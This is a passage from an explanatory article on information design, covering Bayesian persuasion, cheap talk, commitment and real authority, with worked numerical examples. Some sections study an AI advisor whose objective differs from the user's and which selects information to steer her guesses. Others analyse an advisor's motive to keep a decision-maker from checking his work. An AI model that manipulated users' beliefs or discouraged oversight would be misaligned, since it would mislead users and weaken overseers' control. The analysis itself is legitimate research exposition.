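| 2/3 | 2/7 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| 1 | 3/7 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

An advisor who wants every project rejected stays silent and the decision-maker approves none, while one who wants every project approved gets her to approve 60. Her success rate is the same with both advisors, and she has no reason to prefer either. Her success rate is therefore a poor guide to who determines the decisions, and the size of the triangle is a better one.

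Outcomes with equal accuracy lie on a line parallel to that edge. At 80% accuracy, total approvals can range from 10 (all good) to 50 (30 good and 20 bad). The 80/20 review, with 38 approvals, lies on the 80% line.

The official can shrink the triangle if she has a good enough source of her own. Bergemann and Morris find that a decision-maker's own information restricts the possible outcomes only if it would change her decision if she had no advisor. Here the source must be right more than 70% of the time, since a weaker one would never lift her belief from 30% to above 50%. A source that is right 65% of the time leaves the triangle unchanged, assuming the advisor can see what it reports. A source that is right 80% of the time moves the sloping edge to the 80% line and lowers the maximum number of approvals he can win from 60 to 50.

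### A misaligned AI and a user guessing bits

The official, who judges one project at a time, gains nothing from her advisor's best policy, but someone who relies on one report for many connected decisions can gain a little. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies this case with an AI as the advisor. The state is a string of n bits, and the user guesses every bit and scores the number she gets right. The AI's objective is for her to guess 1 as often as possible, whatever their true values. The AI sees the whole string but must commit to an information policy, which the user knows. With a single bit that has a 30% chance of being 1, this is the same as the approval example.

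Let R₀ be the user's average score if she guesses from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any policy that is optimal for the AI, her average score is at most

$$\frac{n + R_0}{2}$$

She can therefore make up at most half the gap between her score from the prior alone, R₀, and a perfect score. Guessing from the prior gets at least half of the n bits right, so R₀ is at least n/2, and her score with the AI is at most 3/2 of her score without it.

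The proof starts from a conflict of interest. For each bit, count one point if the user is right and one point if she guesses 1. If the bit is 0, the count is always 1, because she either guesses 0 and is right or guesses 1 and is wrong. If the bit is 1, the count is at most 2. Let P be the average number of bits that are 1, R the average number she guesses correctly, and S the average number she guesses as 1. Then R + S ≤ n + P, so the more often the AI gets her to guess 1, the lower the limit on how many bits she can guess correctly.

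The AI can always get the user to guess 1 fairly often. One way is to draw a second string at random from the prior and show her both strings without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so she is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. If a bit has probability p of being 1, she then guesses 1 for it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². No policy can raise that probability above 2p, or above 1 if p exceeds 1/2, which is the same limit that held the advisor to 60 approvals. Drawing a second string always raises the probability at least halfway from p to this limit.

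Now add up the upper limits for all the bits and call the total M. The AI's best policy gives it at least (P + M)/2, and the user's score on the prior alone works out as R₀ = n + P − M. Putting these into the first inequality gives

$$R \;\le\; n + P - \frac{P+M}{2} \;=\; \frac{n+R_0}{2}$$

This is only a ceiling, and the user may score far below it. If the bits are independent, the AI can treat each one separately and reach its upper limit on all of them, so the user gains nothing. With 100 unrelated projects, each 30% likely to be good, the formula gives a ceiling of 85 right decisions, but she gets the same 70 as before. She also gains little if the bits are nearly independent. If every string is at least 95% as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual chances, she gains at most 5 bits in 100.

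Connections between the bits can help the user because a message about one bit also reveals something about others. Whenever she guesses 1 on a bit that she would otherwise guess as 0, the AI would like her to think 0 and 1 are equally likely, but it may be unable to arrange this for all the bits at once. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which only six strings are possible. On the prior alone, the user gets 3.1 bits right on average. The AI's separate limits for the six bits add up to 5.8 guesses of 1, but the connections between the bits hold it to 5. One of its optimal policies uses four messages, and after one of them, which she sees 20% of the time, the user is certain of four bits. Under this policy she gets 3.9 bits right on average, and her gain of 0.8 equals the amount by which the AI falls short of its limits. Her score is 39/31 of what it would be without the AI,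 or about 26% higher. The largest possible ratio is unknown, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

None of these figures is a guaranteed benefit. If several policies are equally good for the AI, Yachbes and Tardos base the figures on the one that is best for the user, but the AI has no reason to choose that one. She is guaranteed only a score of at least R₀ (the no-harm guarantee), and that guarantee fails if she is wrong about the AI's policy.

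### Closer aims can mean less information

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that an advisor may tell the decision-maker less when his aims are closer to hers, which contrasts with earlier work on strategic communication. Closer aims have two opposing effects. The advisor gains more from informing her because she responds to information more as he would like, but he also needs to give her less information to get the action he wants.

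The approval example shows the second effect if we vary how sure the official must be before she approves. A lower threshold brings her closer to an advisor who wants everything approved:

| Her threshold | Approved without advice | Approved under his best policy | Bad projects he exposes (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 50% | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 40% | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

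As the decision-maker's threshold falls, the advisor gets more approvals and exposes fewer bad projects. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he is never worse off when her preferences move closer to his. His gain from persuasion can still shrink, and in the last row it is zero.

In every row, she would do equally well by her own standards if she relied on her prior alone, so the last column does not measure how much he helps her. At a threshold of 75%, he exposes 60 bad projects, but she would have rejected those anyway, and she is indifferent between approving and rejecting the other 40.

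Changing the advisor's aims instead of the decision-maker's can have no effect until the change passes a threshold, and then a very large one. Suppose he still gets 1 for each approval but loses c whenever she approves a bad project. If c is 0.9, he still gains 0.1 from each bad project she approves, so he recommends the same 30 bad projects as before and she is right 70% of the time. Once c exceeds 1, he no longer wants any bad project approved, so he tells her everything and she is right every time.

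## Commitment, credibility and cheap talk

The 60 approvals in the approval example depend on the advisor's promise, made before he knows anything about a project, to recommend every good one and only 3/7 of the bad ones. When he learns that a project is bad, he would still rather recommend it, and the decision-maker can't tell from the word "approve" whether he has kept his promise.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model removes this problem with two assumptions that economists often treat as one, called "commitment". The advisor can't depart from his policy after learning the state, and the decision-maker knows the policy. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) likewise separates the usual assumption into logically distinct elements.

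The advisor needs a rule that binds him and that the official can read. Suppose a clerk will apply his rule exactly, but the official can't read it. If she approved every file marked "approve", his best rule would be to mark them all that way. She can work this out, so the mark gives her no information and she rejects everything. Now suppose she can read the rule, but he can alter the clerk's files. He would change every "reject" to "approve", so she would again ignore the recommendations.

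### Cheap talk

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed advice without commitment in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their advisor knows the state and sends a message that carries no direct penalty or reward, does not bind him and cannot be checked. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*.

The best-known example in "Strategic Information Transmission" can be applied to an official who sets a budget between 0 and 1. The right budget, t, is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The advisor knows t but wants her to spend b more than t, and each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual budget and their own ideal. If she took his reports at face value, he would overstate t by b. She would then learn to subtract b, and he would add more, so he cannot keep conveying t exactly.

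The advisor can be credible when he reports rough categories. If b is 0.05, he can say "small" when t is below 0.13, "medium" when it is between 0.13 and 0.47, and "large" above that. The official then sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. When t is 0.1, the advisor wants a budget of 0.15. He says "small" because 0.07 is closer to 0.15 than the 0.30 he would get by saying "medium".

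The categories have to get longer as t rises. At the boundary between two of them the advisor must be indifferent, so his ideal, which is b above the boundary, must lie halfway between the two budgets. If the lower category has length L and the upper one L′, the budgets are L/2 below the boundary and L′/2 above it, and the halfway point is (L′ − L)/4 above it. Each category is therefore 4b longer than the one below, and N categories fit between 0 and 1 only if

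$$2b\,N(N-1) < 1$$

This allows seven categories when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, it allows only one, so he tells her nothing. Crawford and Sobel show that, in general, communication becomes coarser as the two parties' interests diverge. With commitment, however, he may tell her less when their aims are closer.

Cheap talk can also fail when the parties' aims are close. If the official ignores the advisor, he has no reason to make his advice informative, and if his advice is uninformative, she is right to ignore it.

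### No approvals without commitment

The advisor in the approval example is in a weaker position than the one who wants a slightly larger budget, because he wants approval whatever the state. If one message led to approval more often than another, he would always send that one, so every message he uses must lead to approval equally often. The official's posteriors average 30%, so at least one of those messages leaves her belief at 30% or lower, where she rejects. She must therefore reject after every message he uses, and he gets no approvals.

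Commitment therefore gets the advisor 60 more approvals per 100 projects, but it doesn't help the decision-maker, who decides correctly on 70 of them either way.

Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid generalised this argument in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020), which covers advisors whose aims are known and do not depend on the state. As *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) explains, such an advisor must expect the same payoff from every message he sends. An advisor with commitment can draw a straight line between any two points on the graph of his payoff against her belief, but one without it can connect only points at the same height. The most he can get is the *quasiconcave envelope* of his payoff, which is the lowest curve on or above it that never falls and then rises again. In the approval example, the payoff steps up once and never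 falls, so the envelope is the same as the payoff, and the most he can get at a belief of 30% is 0.

Advisors of this kind can sometimes influence decisions. Suppose a town needs either a road or a bridge, with equal probability. The official builds one of them only if she is at least 75% sure that it is the one needed, and otherwise builds nothing. Her advisor is a contractor who earns 1 from a road and 0.6 from a bridge. If she built whatever he named, he would always name the road. But suppose he names each half the time and is right 75% of the time. After "road" she is exactly at her threshold, where she is indifferent between building it and building nothing, so she is willing to build it only 60% of the time. After "bridge" she always builds. He then expects 0.6 from either word and has no reason to cheat.

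With commitment, the advisor could earn about 0.87 by naming the bridge only when it is certainly the one needed. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* shows that the outcome without commitment is also inefficient, because when the advisor's aims don't depend on the state, cheap talk is efficient only if he is certain to get his favourite action. In the example, the official could build the road every time she heard "road" without being worse off, but then the advisor would never say "bridge".

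### When the policy binds only some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies the range between full commitment and none. The advisor publicly announces how a review will work. With probability χ, the reviewers follow the announcement. Otherwise, the advisor learns the state and chooses the message himself. The decision-maker sees the message but not whether it came from the reviewers or the advisor. When χ is 1, this is Bayesian persuasion, and when χ is 0, it is cheap talk.

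In the approval example, an advisor who can interfere always writes "approve". Suppose the announced review recommends every good project and a share x of the bad ones. In 100 projects, the official then sees "approve" on all 30 good ones and on 70[χx + (1 − χ)] bad ones. She follows the recommendation only if the second number is no more than 30, which requires

$$x \le 1 - \frac{4}{7\chi}$$

| Probability that the policy binds (χ) | Share of bad projects the announced review can recommend | Approvals in 100 |
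|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/7 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 2/7 | 60 |
| 4/7 (about 57%) | 0 | 60 |
| Below 4/7 | no review works | 0 |

The advisor keeps all 60 approvals as long as χ, the probability that the policy binds, is at least 4/7. He announces a stricter review to offset the bad projects he will recommend when the policy doesn't bind. At exactly 4/7, the announced review is perfectly accurate, and all 30 bad projects that get approved come from the cases where it doesn't bind. Below 4/7, even a perfect review isn't enough. If χ is 0.5, for example, he recommends 30 good projects and 35 bad ones, so the official believes a recommended project has only a 46% chance of being good, and she rejects them all.

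The theorem in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the same threshold. Under its credibility constraint, the messages that benefit the advisor most must occur in each state at least as often as he interferes in that state. Under his best policy, the project is bad and the message is "approve" 30% of the time, while the project is bad and he interferes (1 − χ) × 70% of the time. So the constraint is 0.3 ≥ 0.7(1 − χ), or χ ≥ 4/7. The matching constraint for good projects always holds.

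An advisor who failed to adjust would lose the official's approval much sooner as χ fell. If he announced the original review, with its 3/7, when χ was 0.8, "approve" would appear on 30 good projects and 38 bad ones. The official's belief would be 44%, and she would reject all 68. His best policy under full commitment leaves her indifferent between approving and rejecting, so any suspicion of interference would make her reject.

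How much commitment the advisor needs depends on the decision-maker's prior belief. If she thought only 10% of projects were good, the policy would have to bind 8/9 of the time, but if she thought 45% were good, it would have to bind only 2/11 of the time.

Lipnowski and colleagues call the sudden fall from 60 approvals to none a collapse of trust. They prove that whenever an advisor of this kind benefits from commitment, his payoff collapses at some prior and some level of credibility. They also find that collapses almost never happen right at full credibility, so an institution that is nearly always independent is nearly as persuasive as one that always is.

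Weaker commitment can also help the decision-maker. In their main example, a head of state asks the central bank for a report that will encourage a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure that it is bad, and a small one (1) in between:

| Probability that the bank is independent | The leader's best report | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
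|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves the firm's belief to 25% or 75% | 1.5 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | Fully accurate when the bank is independent | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | No information | 1 | 1/4 |

With a fully independent bank, the leader softens the bad news so that the firm still makes a small investment. When the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, good news influences the firm only if the official report fully reveals bad news, and the firm benefits from that disclosure. The decision-maker in the approval example cannot gain this way, because a "reject" under the advisor's best policy already means that the project is certainly bad.

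All these payoffs depend on the assumption that the parties settle on the equilibrium the advisor likes best. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), the same three economists concede that this assumption is less compelling when the advisor's commitment is weak.

### What can replace a binding policy

An official may know how often her advisor recommends approval without being able to see how he reaches his recommendations. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study an advisor who can tamper with his messages as long as their overall frequencies stay the same. Their examples are universities that publish grade distributions and credit rating agencies whose distribution of ratings is public. A policy is *credible* if the advisor cannot gain by such tampering.

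In the approval example, the official would know that the advisor recommends 60 projects in 100. The advisor could secretly recommend a bad project in place of a good one, but he would still get 60 approvals, so he gains nothing. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible in this sense whenever the advisor's payoff doesn't depend on the state. Publishing the totals can then replace a binding policy.

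Their example of a used-car seller, which uses the same numbers as the approval example, shows how easily this can fail. The seller gets 2 for any car she sells. An unsold good car is worth 1 to her, and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. If buyers trusted a "pass" on 60 cars in 100, she could fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. She would make the same number of sales and keep the good cars. Buyers foresee this, so she sells nothing. A school that gains more from placing able students than weak ones has the opposite incentive. It would lose money by passing weak students in place of able ones, so its best policy under full commitment remains credible.

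The advisor in the approval example falls exactly between the seller and the school, because he neither gains nor loses by swapping good projects for bad ones. If he picked his 60 recommendations at random, only 18 would be good, but an official who trusted him would still approve all 60. A small bonus for approved projects that turn out well would give him a reason to be honest. If the developers of bad projects paid him even a small bribe, none of his useful recommendations would be credible. The method also needs many cases, since a single recommendation has no frequency to check.

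A track record can also substitute for commitment. *Persuasion for the long run*, by James Best and Daniel Quigley, considers an advisor who faces a series of decision-makers, each of whom sees some record of his past accuracy. A full public record often forces the parties into punishments that lower payoffs, even when it measures accuracy perfectly. Coarse summary statistics, like those common online, can support the full Bayesian persuasion outcome without these losses. But the record requires feedback, and an official who rejects a project may never learn whether it was good.

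An advisor can also do without commitment if he can hide tests but not forge them. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* studies an advisor who designs his own tests and a decision-maker who can verify any test he shows her but doesn't know how many he was able to run. He can still get his full-commitment payoff if he can always run at least one test and she has a response that punishes him, which in the approval example means rejecting the project. Suppose he is equally likely to be able to run one test or two. A test that passes 3/7 of bad projects would no longer work, because after a failure he would repeat it if he could and show her only the pass. If he instead uses a test that passes every good project and about 32% of bad ones, retries raise the share of bad projects that pass to 3/7. She approves if he shows her a pass and rejects if he shows her nothing, so he gets the same 60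 approvals as with commitment.

### A laboratory test

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people respond to commitment as the theory predicts. They recruited 384 New York University undergraduates for 24 sessions of 25 rounds, and re-paired them at random between rounds. In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

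The sender first announced a plan giving the probability of each message for each colour. She then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan for that colour. Both players knew the probability that the computer would use the announced plan rather than the revised one, which was 20%, 80% or 100% (at 100% there was no revision). In half of the treatments, senders could send any message. In the others, they could stay silent but could not misstate the ball's colour.

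Commitment should make senders more informative when the rules let them lie, and less informative when the rules only let them conceal. Without commitment, senders who can lie will say "red" every time. If they can only conceal, receivers treat silence as bad news, so senders without commitment end up revealing everything. Commitment lets them reveal less by planning to stay silent about all red balls and some blue ones.

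Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an ideal receiver who applies Bayes' rule to the messages. A correlation of 0 means that the messages are useless to her, and 1 means that they reveal the colour. When the announced plan applied 80% of the time, the last ten rounds gave these averages, set beside the values implied by the equilibrium strategies:

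| | Announced plan: predicted | Announced plan: observed | Secret revision: predicted | Secret revision: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sender can only conceal | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.99 |

After seeing the ball, senders behaved almost exactly as predicted. Their plans moved in the predicted direction but not far enough. Across treatments, more commitment led senders to convey more information when they could lie and less when they could only conceal, as the theory predicts. Receivers gave more attention to the announced plan when it was more likely to apply.

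Even with full commitment, senders who could lie conveyed less information than senders who could only conceal it, although the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders chose their plans as if the plans would not bind them. A dislike of lying cannot explain the gap, because it would have made the senders who could lie more informative. The gap gives regulators a reason to make misreporting harder even where advisors can commit.

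When commitment was low, senders who could lie conveyed more information than the theory predicts. Fréchette and colleagues note that earlier cheap-talk experiments also found this, and that receivers in those experiments trusted messages too much. The prediction that advisors without commitment gain nothing therefore depends on audiences being more suspicious than they often are.

### Is an AI system committed?

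*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about competition between AI providers, assumes that each provider commits to a rule for continuing any conversation. To justify this assumption, the paper gives the example of a provider that fixes the weights of a particular version of its language model and deploys it. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds.

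A language model comes close to the commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes. Once its weights, instructions and settings are fixed, it gives each possible answer to a given question with a fixed probability, and those probabilities are an information policy. The developer chose the weights before the user's case came up and can't quietly change them during the conversation, whereas a human advisor can decide to make an exception after seeing the file. Outsiders can also put the same thousand questions to a model and count its errors, a test few human advisors would agree to.

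But fixed weights satisfy only the first of the two assumptions. The second, which Collina and colleagues state separately, is that the user knows every provider's conversation rule. Real users rarely know any such rule, and nobody can work out a model's policy by inspecting its weights. A user who relies on fixed weights alone is in the same position as the official with the clerk, because the rule may be binding but could still be "recommend everything".

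The commitment is also weaker than it looks, because developers replace models with new versions. Companies that build products on a model also add their own instructions, which users often can't see, and the same weights can give different advice under different instructions. An outside test therefore describes one version under one set of instructions, and the user may be using a different version or a model with different instructions.

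Her doubt about this works in the same way as χ. Suppose an independent laboratory has published the error rates of an AI project reviewer, and the official thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has since changed the reviewer to recommend every project. She will follow its recommendations only if the tested version recommends no more than 2/7 of bad projects. If she thinks the chance of such a change is above 3/7, she will ignore even a reviewer that made no errors in testing.

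What commitment means for the AI advisor's power depends on what she believes about it. For an AI whose developer wants every project approved, the possibilities in the approval example are:

| The policy | What the official believes | Approvals in 100 | Right decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, and designed to win the most approvals | She knows the policy | 60 | 70 |
| Unknown to her, or open to change at any time | She knows she can't rely on it | 0 | 70 |
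| Recommends everything | She thinks it is the policy in the first row | 100 | 30 |

If an AI system is committed to a policy and users know that policy, its developer has the full power that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, and the official is no worse off than she would be without advice. If either condition fails, the developer loses this power only when users notice. Users who keep trusting the system give the developer more power than commitment would, and are worse off as a result.

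Some suspicion can even help the official. Suppose she puts the chance of tampering at 20%, the developer tightens the tested version to recommend only 2/7 of bad projects to keep her trust, and nobody ever tampers with it. She then approves 30 good projects and 20 bad ones, and is right about 80 of 100 projects. If she put the chance at 50%, she would reject everything and be right about only 70, even if the reviewer never made a mistake.

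## Formal authority and effective authority

The official in the approval example always keeps her right to decide, but her advisor still influences how many projects she approves. She approves 60 in 100 if he commits to his best policy, and all 100 if she still trusts that policy after he abandons it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents the standard economic model of the difference between having the right to decide and controlling the decision, and uses the term "real authority" for effective authority.

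Aghion and Tirole take their examples from large organisations. Shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose. A country's president actually controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Max Weber noticed the same thing in bureaucracies, where officials control much of the machinery they run without owning any of it. Like Weber, Aghion and Tirole attribute this control to what subordinates know and their superiors don't.

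### How often the advisor gets his way

In the model, a principal (the decision-maker) hires an agent (the advisor) to find a project. There are at least three candidates, which look identical at the start, and the parties can carry out at most one. Doing nothing is worth 0 to each party. Some candidates are bad enough that neither party would choose a project at random.

1. The principal keeps the right to choose the project or gives it to the agent.
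2. Both investigate privately. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does so with probability e.
3. Whoever lacks the right to choose tells the other as much or as little as they like of what they have learned.
4. Whoever has the right to choose picks a project or does nothing.

The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. If they carry out the agent's favourite instead, she gets αB on average. The *congruence parameter* α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far his interests overlap with hers. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, each party gains from just one of them, and α is the probability that both gain from the same one. Investigating costs her g(E), which rises increasingly fast as E approaches 1.

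If the principal keeps the right to choose, her expected payoff is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

The principal is informed with probability E and then picks her favourite option, which is worth B to her. If she is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E, the agent is informed with probability e. He then proposes his favourite and she accepts it. The agent therefore has effective authority with probability (1 − E)e.

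Suppose E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.6. In 100 decisions:

| Who is informed | Decisions | What happens | Average value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, with or without the agent | 20 | She picks her favourite | B |
| Only the agent | 72 | She accepts his favourite | 0.6B |
| Neither | 8 | Nothing | 0 |

The agent has effective authority over 72 of every 100 decisions, and the principal gets 0.632B on average before the cost of investigating. In the simplest version of the model, the two have the same favourite project in about 43 of those 72 decisions. In the other 29, the agent chooses a project the principal would not have chosen.

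If she gave him the right to choose and nobody's efforts changed, she would get 0.56B, which is 0.072B less than if she kept it. The whole difference comes from the 18 cases in 100 in which both are informed. Aghion and Tirole show that the right to decide matters only in those cases, because when only one of them is informed, the other has no proposal to make and accepts the informed one's. Even when both are informed, they disagree only 40% of the time, so keeping the right to decide changes about 7 decisions in 100.

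Delegating formal authority gives the agent more reason to investigate and the principal less, because the principal can no longer overrule the agent. Aghion and Tirole treat the agent's added initiative and the principal's loss of control as the basic trade-off in delegation.

### Why she rubber-stamps

The principal knows that the agent is proposing his own favourite project. Accepting it is still worth αB to her on average, while refusing is worth 0 and choosing a project blindly would probably be worth less than 0. So when she is uninformed, she has no reason to overrule him, although she can do so at any time.

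Aghion and Tirole point out that the decision-maker's formal authority has no effect in these cases only because they assume that the advisor's favourite project never harms her. Suppose one of the projects he might favour would lose her money. If he can prove what a project is worth, she can refuse to approve his proposal until he shows that it isn't the harmful one. She can then use her right to decide to get information from him, even though she has none of her own.

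How hard she investigates depends on what she would get without investigating. A slightly higher E gives her B more often, but it also replaces some cases in which she would have received eαB anyway. She stops when the net benefit equals the extra cost:

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g'(E)$$

Here g′(E) is the cost of a small further increase in E. She investigates less when the agent's interests are closer to hers and when he is better informed. To put numbers on this, let B be 1, α be 0.6 and the cost be 1.15E², and suppose the advisor's ability fixes e:

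| Advisor's chance of being informed (e) | Her chance of being informed (E) | His effective authority | Her payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 35% | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 72% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 83% | 0.63 |

As the advisor improves, he has a proposal more often and the decision-maker checks less often, so his effective authority grows. She is also better off. A decision-maker who hands more decisions to a capable advisor may be acting sensibly, and his growing authority is not in itself evidence that he is harming her.

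This depends on her knowing α. Suppose e is 0.9 and she thinks α is 0.9 when it is 0.3. She then investigates with probability 0.08 instead of 0.32, and her payoff is 0.32 instead of the 0.39 she would get with a correct estimate.

### Overload, urgency and withheld help

A principal with more subordinates has less attention for each. Aghion and Tirole model this by making the cost of investigating depend on her total effort across all the decisions she supervises. With the cost function above and an e of 0.9, her total effort would be 0.2 however many decisions she had. If she has ten, each gets 0.02, and her agents have effective authority over 88% of decisions, compared with 72% if she had only one. This share would be higher if agents worked harder when she was less likely to overrule them.

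From that extra effort, Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run organisation is always overloaded. It keeps hiring past the point at which another subordinate would be worth the attention he takes up, because subordinates know that a busy superior can't interfere much. She couldn't achieve the same thing by promising not to interfere, since nobody would believe that she would keep the promise when there was something worth checking.

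The argument holds only if the agent works harder when his proposals are more likely to be accepted. If an AI system analyses every case equally thoroughly, whoever decides, an overloaded superior gets nothing in return for the control she loses. She may also check the AI's work less (a fall in E in Aghion and Tirole's model) for reasons largely unrelated to her workload. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a trade-press article in HRD, reports research by Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues, who found that managers review an AI's work less carefully once they think of it as a coworker.

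Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a new product earns nothing until the principal decides, then earns 1 a month if she has found the best version and 0.6 a month if she accepts the agent's. She finds the best version at a steady rate of 0.5 a month, which gives her about a 39% chance in any one month. Each month of checking costs her the 0.6 she would have earned from the agent's version. The best version would earn her an extra 0.4 in each remaining month of sales, so a month of checking is worth about 0.2 times the number of months left. She keeps checking only while more than three months of sales remain.

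If the product will sell for a year, she checks for up to nine months and almost always finds the answer. If it will sell for four months, she checks for one, and the agent's version goes through 61% of the time. If it will sell for three months or less, she signs without checking. Aghion and Tirole prove more generally that a principal is more likely to rubber-stamp a more urgent decision. They also suggest that an agent whose project doesn't suit the principal might submit it late on purpose, although a wary principal could treat lateness as a warning.

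The agent may also be able to make his superior's investigation easier, for example by telling her which projects are worth looking at. Let β be the average fraction of his best payoff that he gets when she picks her favourite project. He gets β if she becomes informed. If she doesn't, he gets his best payoff only when he is informed, which happens with probability e. He therefore helps her only if β is greater than e. An agent who is informed 90% of the time will withhold help unless their interests overlap almost completely, and the better informed he is, the more he prefers that she stay uninformed.

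Some principals have only the right to reverse a decision after work has begun. Suppose reversing costs the principal 2, and the right project is worth 1 to her on small matters and 5 on large ones. If she discovers that the agent chose the wrong project, she will reverse him only on large matters. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, and it gives the agent more effective authority than a rule requiring prior approval would.

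### An advisor who also shapes what can be learned

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent makes a proposal based on what he has learned. He can withhold help, but the principal also investigates, and if she succeeds she learns everything. In Bayesian persuasion, the advisor chooses what evidence will exist, and the decision-maker can't investigate for herself unless the modeller adds that option.

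An advisor who designs the evidence can therefore get his proposals accepted with much less shared interest. In the approval example, if an agent proposed every project, only 30% of his proposals would be good, and the official would refuse them all. Her advisor leaves out enough bad projects that 50% of his proposals are good, which is the share she requires. Aghion and Tirole take the degree of overlap, α, as given, while this advisor can produce exactly as much overlap as he needs.

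The two models can also be combined. Suppose the official independently learns the truth about a random 20% of files, and the advisor can't tell which. His best policy stays the same, because among the files she hasn't checked, "approve" must still mean an even chance that the project is good. She approves the 30% of checked files that are good and 60% of the unchecked files. Out of 100 projects, she approves 54 and makes the right decision on 76.

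The advisor loses 6 approvals because she checks. If he could halve her checking, perhaps by making the files longer, he would regain 3. So besides controlling the evidence she does see, he has the same motive as Aghion and Tirole's well-informed agent to keep her from checking.

### Controlling information or controlling options

A boss can also steer a decision without making it, by limiting the options of the person who does. A regulator lets a company set any price up to a cap, and a head office lets a division spend up to a limit. Economists call this the delegation problem. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) compares it with the persuasion problem. In delegation, the party in control restricts the options of someone who knows the facts, while in persuasion it restricts the information of someone who may choose anything. The paper proves that, under standard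 assumptions, anyone who can solve one problem can solve the other.

The proof in the earlier working-paper version, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), uses a third problem that can be described either way. Suppose project quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An official approves a project if its expected quality meets her standard, which only she knows. A designer offers her three pass marks, 0, 0.4 and 1. She picks one, learns whether the project reaches it, and approves if it does.

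This restricts her options. She would like a pass mark equal to her own standard, but she takes the nearest one on offer. If her standard is 0.5, she picks 0.4. If it is below 0.2, she picks 0 and approves everything. If it is above 0.7, she picks 1 and approves nothing.

Now suppose she can set any standard, and the designer tells her only whether a project's quality is above or below 0.4. Projects below 0.4 have an average quality of 0.2, and those above it have an average of 0.7. If her standard is 0.5, she approves the upper group and rejects the lower one. She approves both groups if her standard is below 0.2, and neither if it is above 0.7. Whatever her standard, she makes the same decisions as before. The two descriptions agree in this example because the midpoint between two pass marks is also the average quality of the projects between them.

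States and decisions swap roles between the two problems, so 0.4 is a decision the official may take when the designer restricts options, but a cutoff between two groups of states when the designer restricts information. Likewise, a price cap, which allows every price up to some level, corresponds to an information policy that reveals every state up to some level and lumps the higher ones together. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use this correspondence to solve a monopoly regulation problem with a result from the persuasion literature. If demand is linear and the firm's possible costs cluster around a single peak, the regulator should set a price cap, and a higher one if the firm is free to leave the market.

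The equivalence covers information policies that either reveal a state or group it with its neighbours, as school grades and credit ratings do. The 2025 version extends it to randomised policies that preserve this kind of ordering, and drops the ordering requirement when the parties' marginal payoffs are linear.

The swap also changes the payoffs, so the theorem doesn't imply that the two methods lead the same person to the same decisions. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk show this with an example that can be restated as the budget decision from the cheap-talk model. The right budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the official's loss is the square of her error. If the designer tells her only whether the right budget is above or below 1/3, she chooses the middle of that range, which is 1/6 or 2/3. If she knows the right budget exactly but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, she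 takes the nearer one, so she switches at their midpoint, 5/12, instead of at 1/3.

The outcomes differ when the right budget lies between 1/3 and 5/12. If it is 0.4, an official who knows only that it is above 1/3 spends 2/3, while one who knows the true figure but has two options spends 1/6. The informed official has a lower mean loss, 0.024 compared with 0.028, because she knows which option is less harmful and can pick it. Restricting information and restricting options can each produce outcomes that the other cannot.

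By the theorem, an advisor who chooses the grades on a report faces the same mathematical problem as a boss who writes the rules on what a subordinate may do. Control over information is therefore not an inherently weaker kind of power, though an advisor and a boss may have different amounts of power over a particular decision. In the approval example, the advisor gets 60 of the 100 projects approved. A boss who could remove the option to reject would get all 100 approved, while one who had to leave both options open to an official who knew the facts would get 30. Which method is stronger depends on whether the boss can remove an option.

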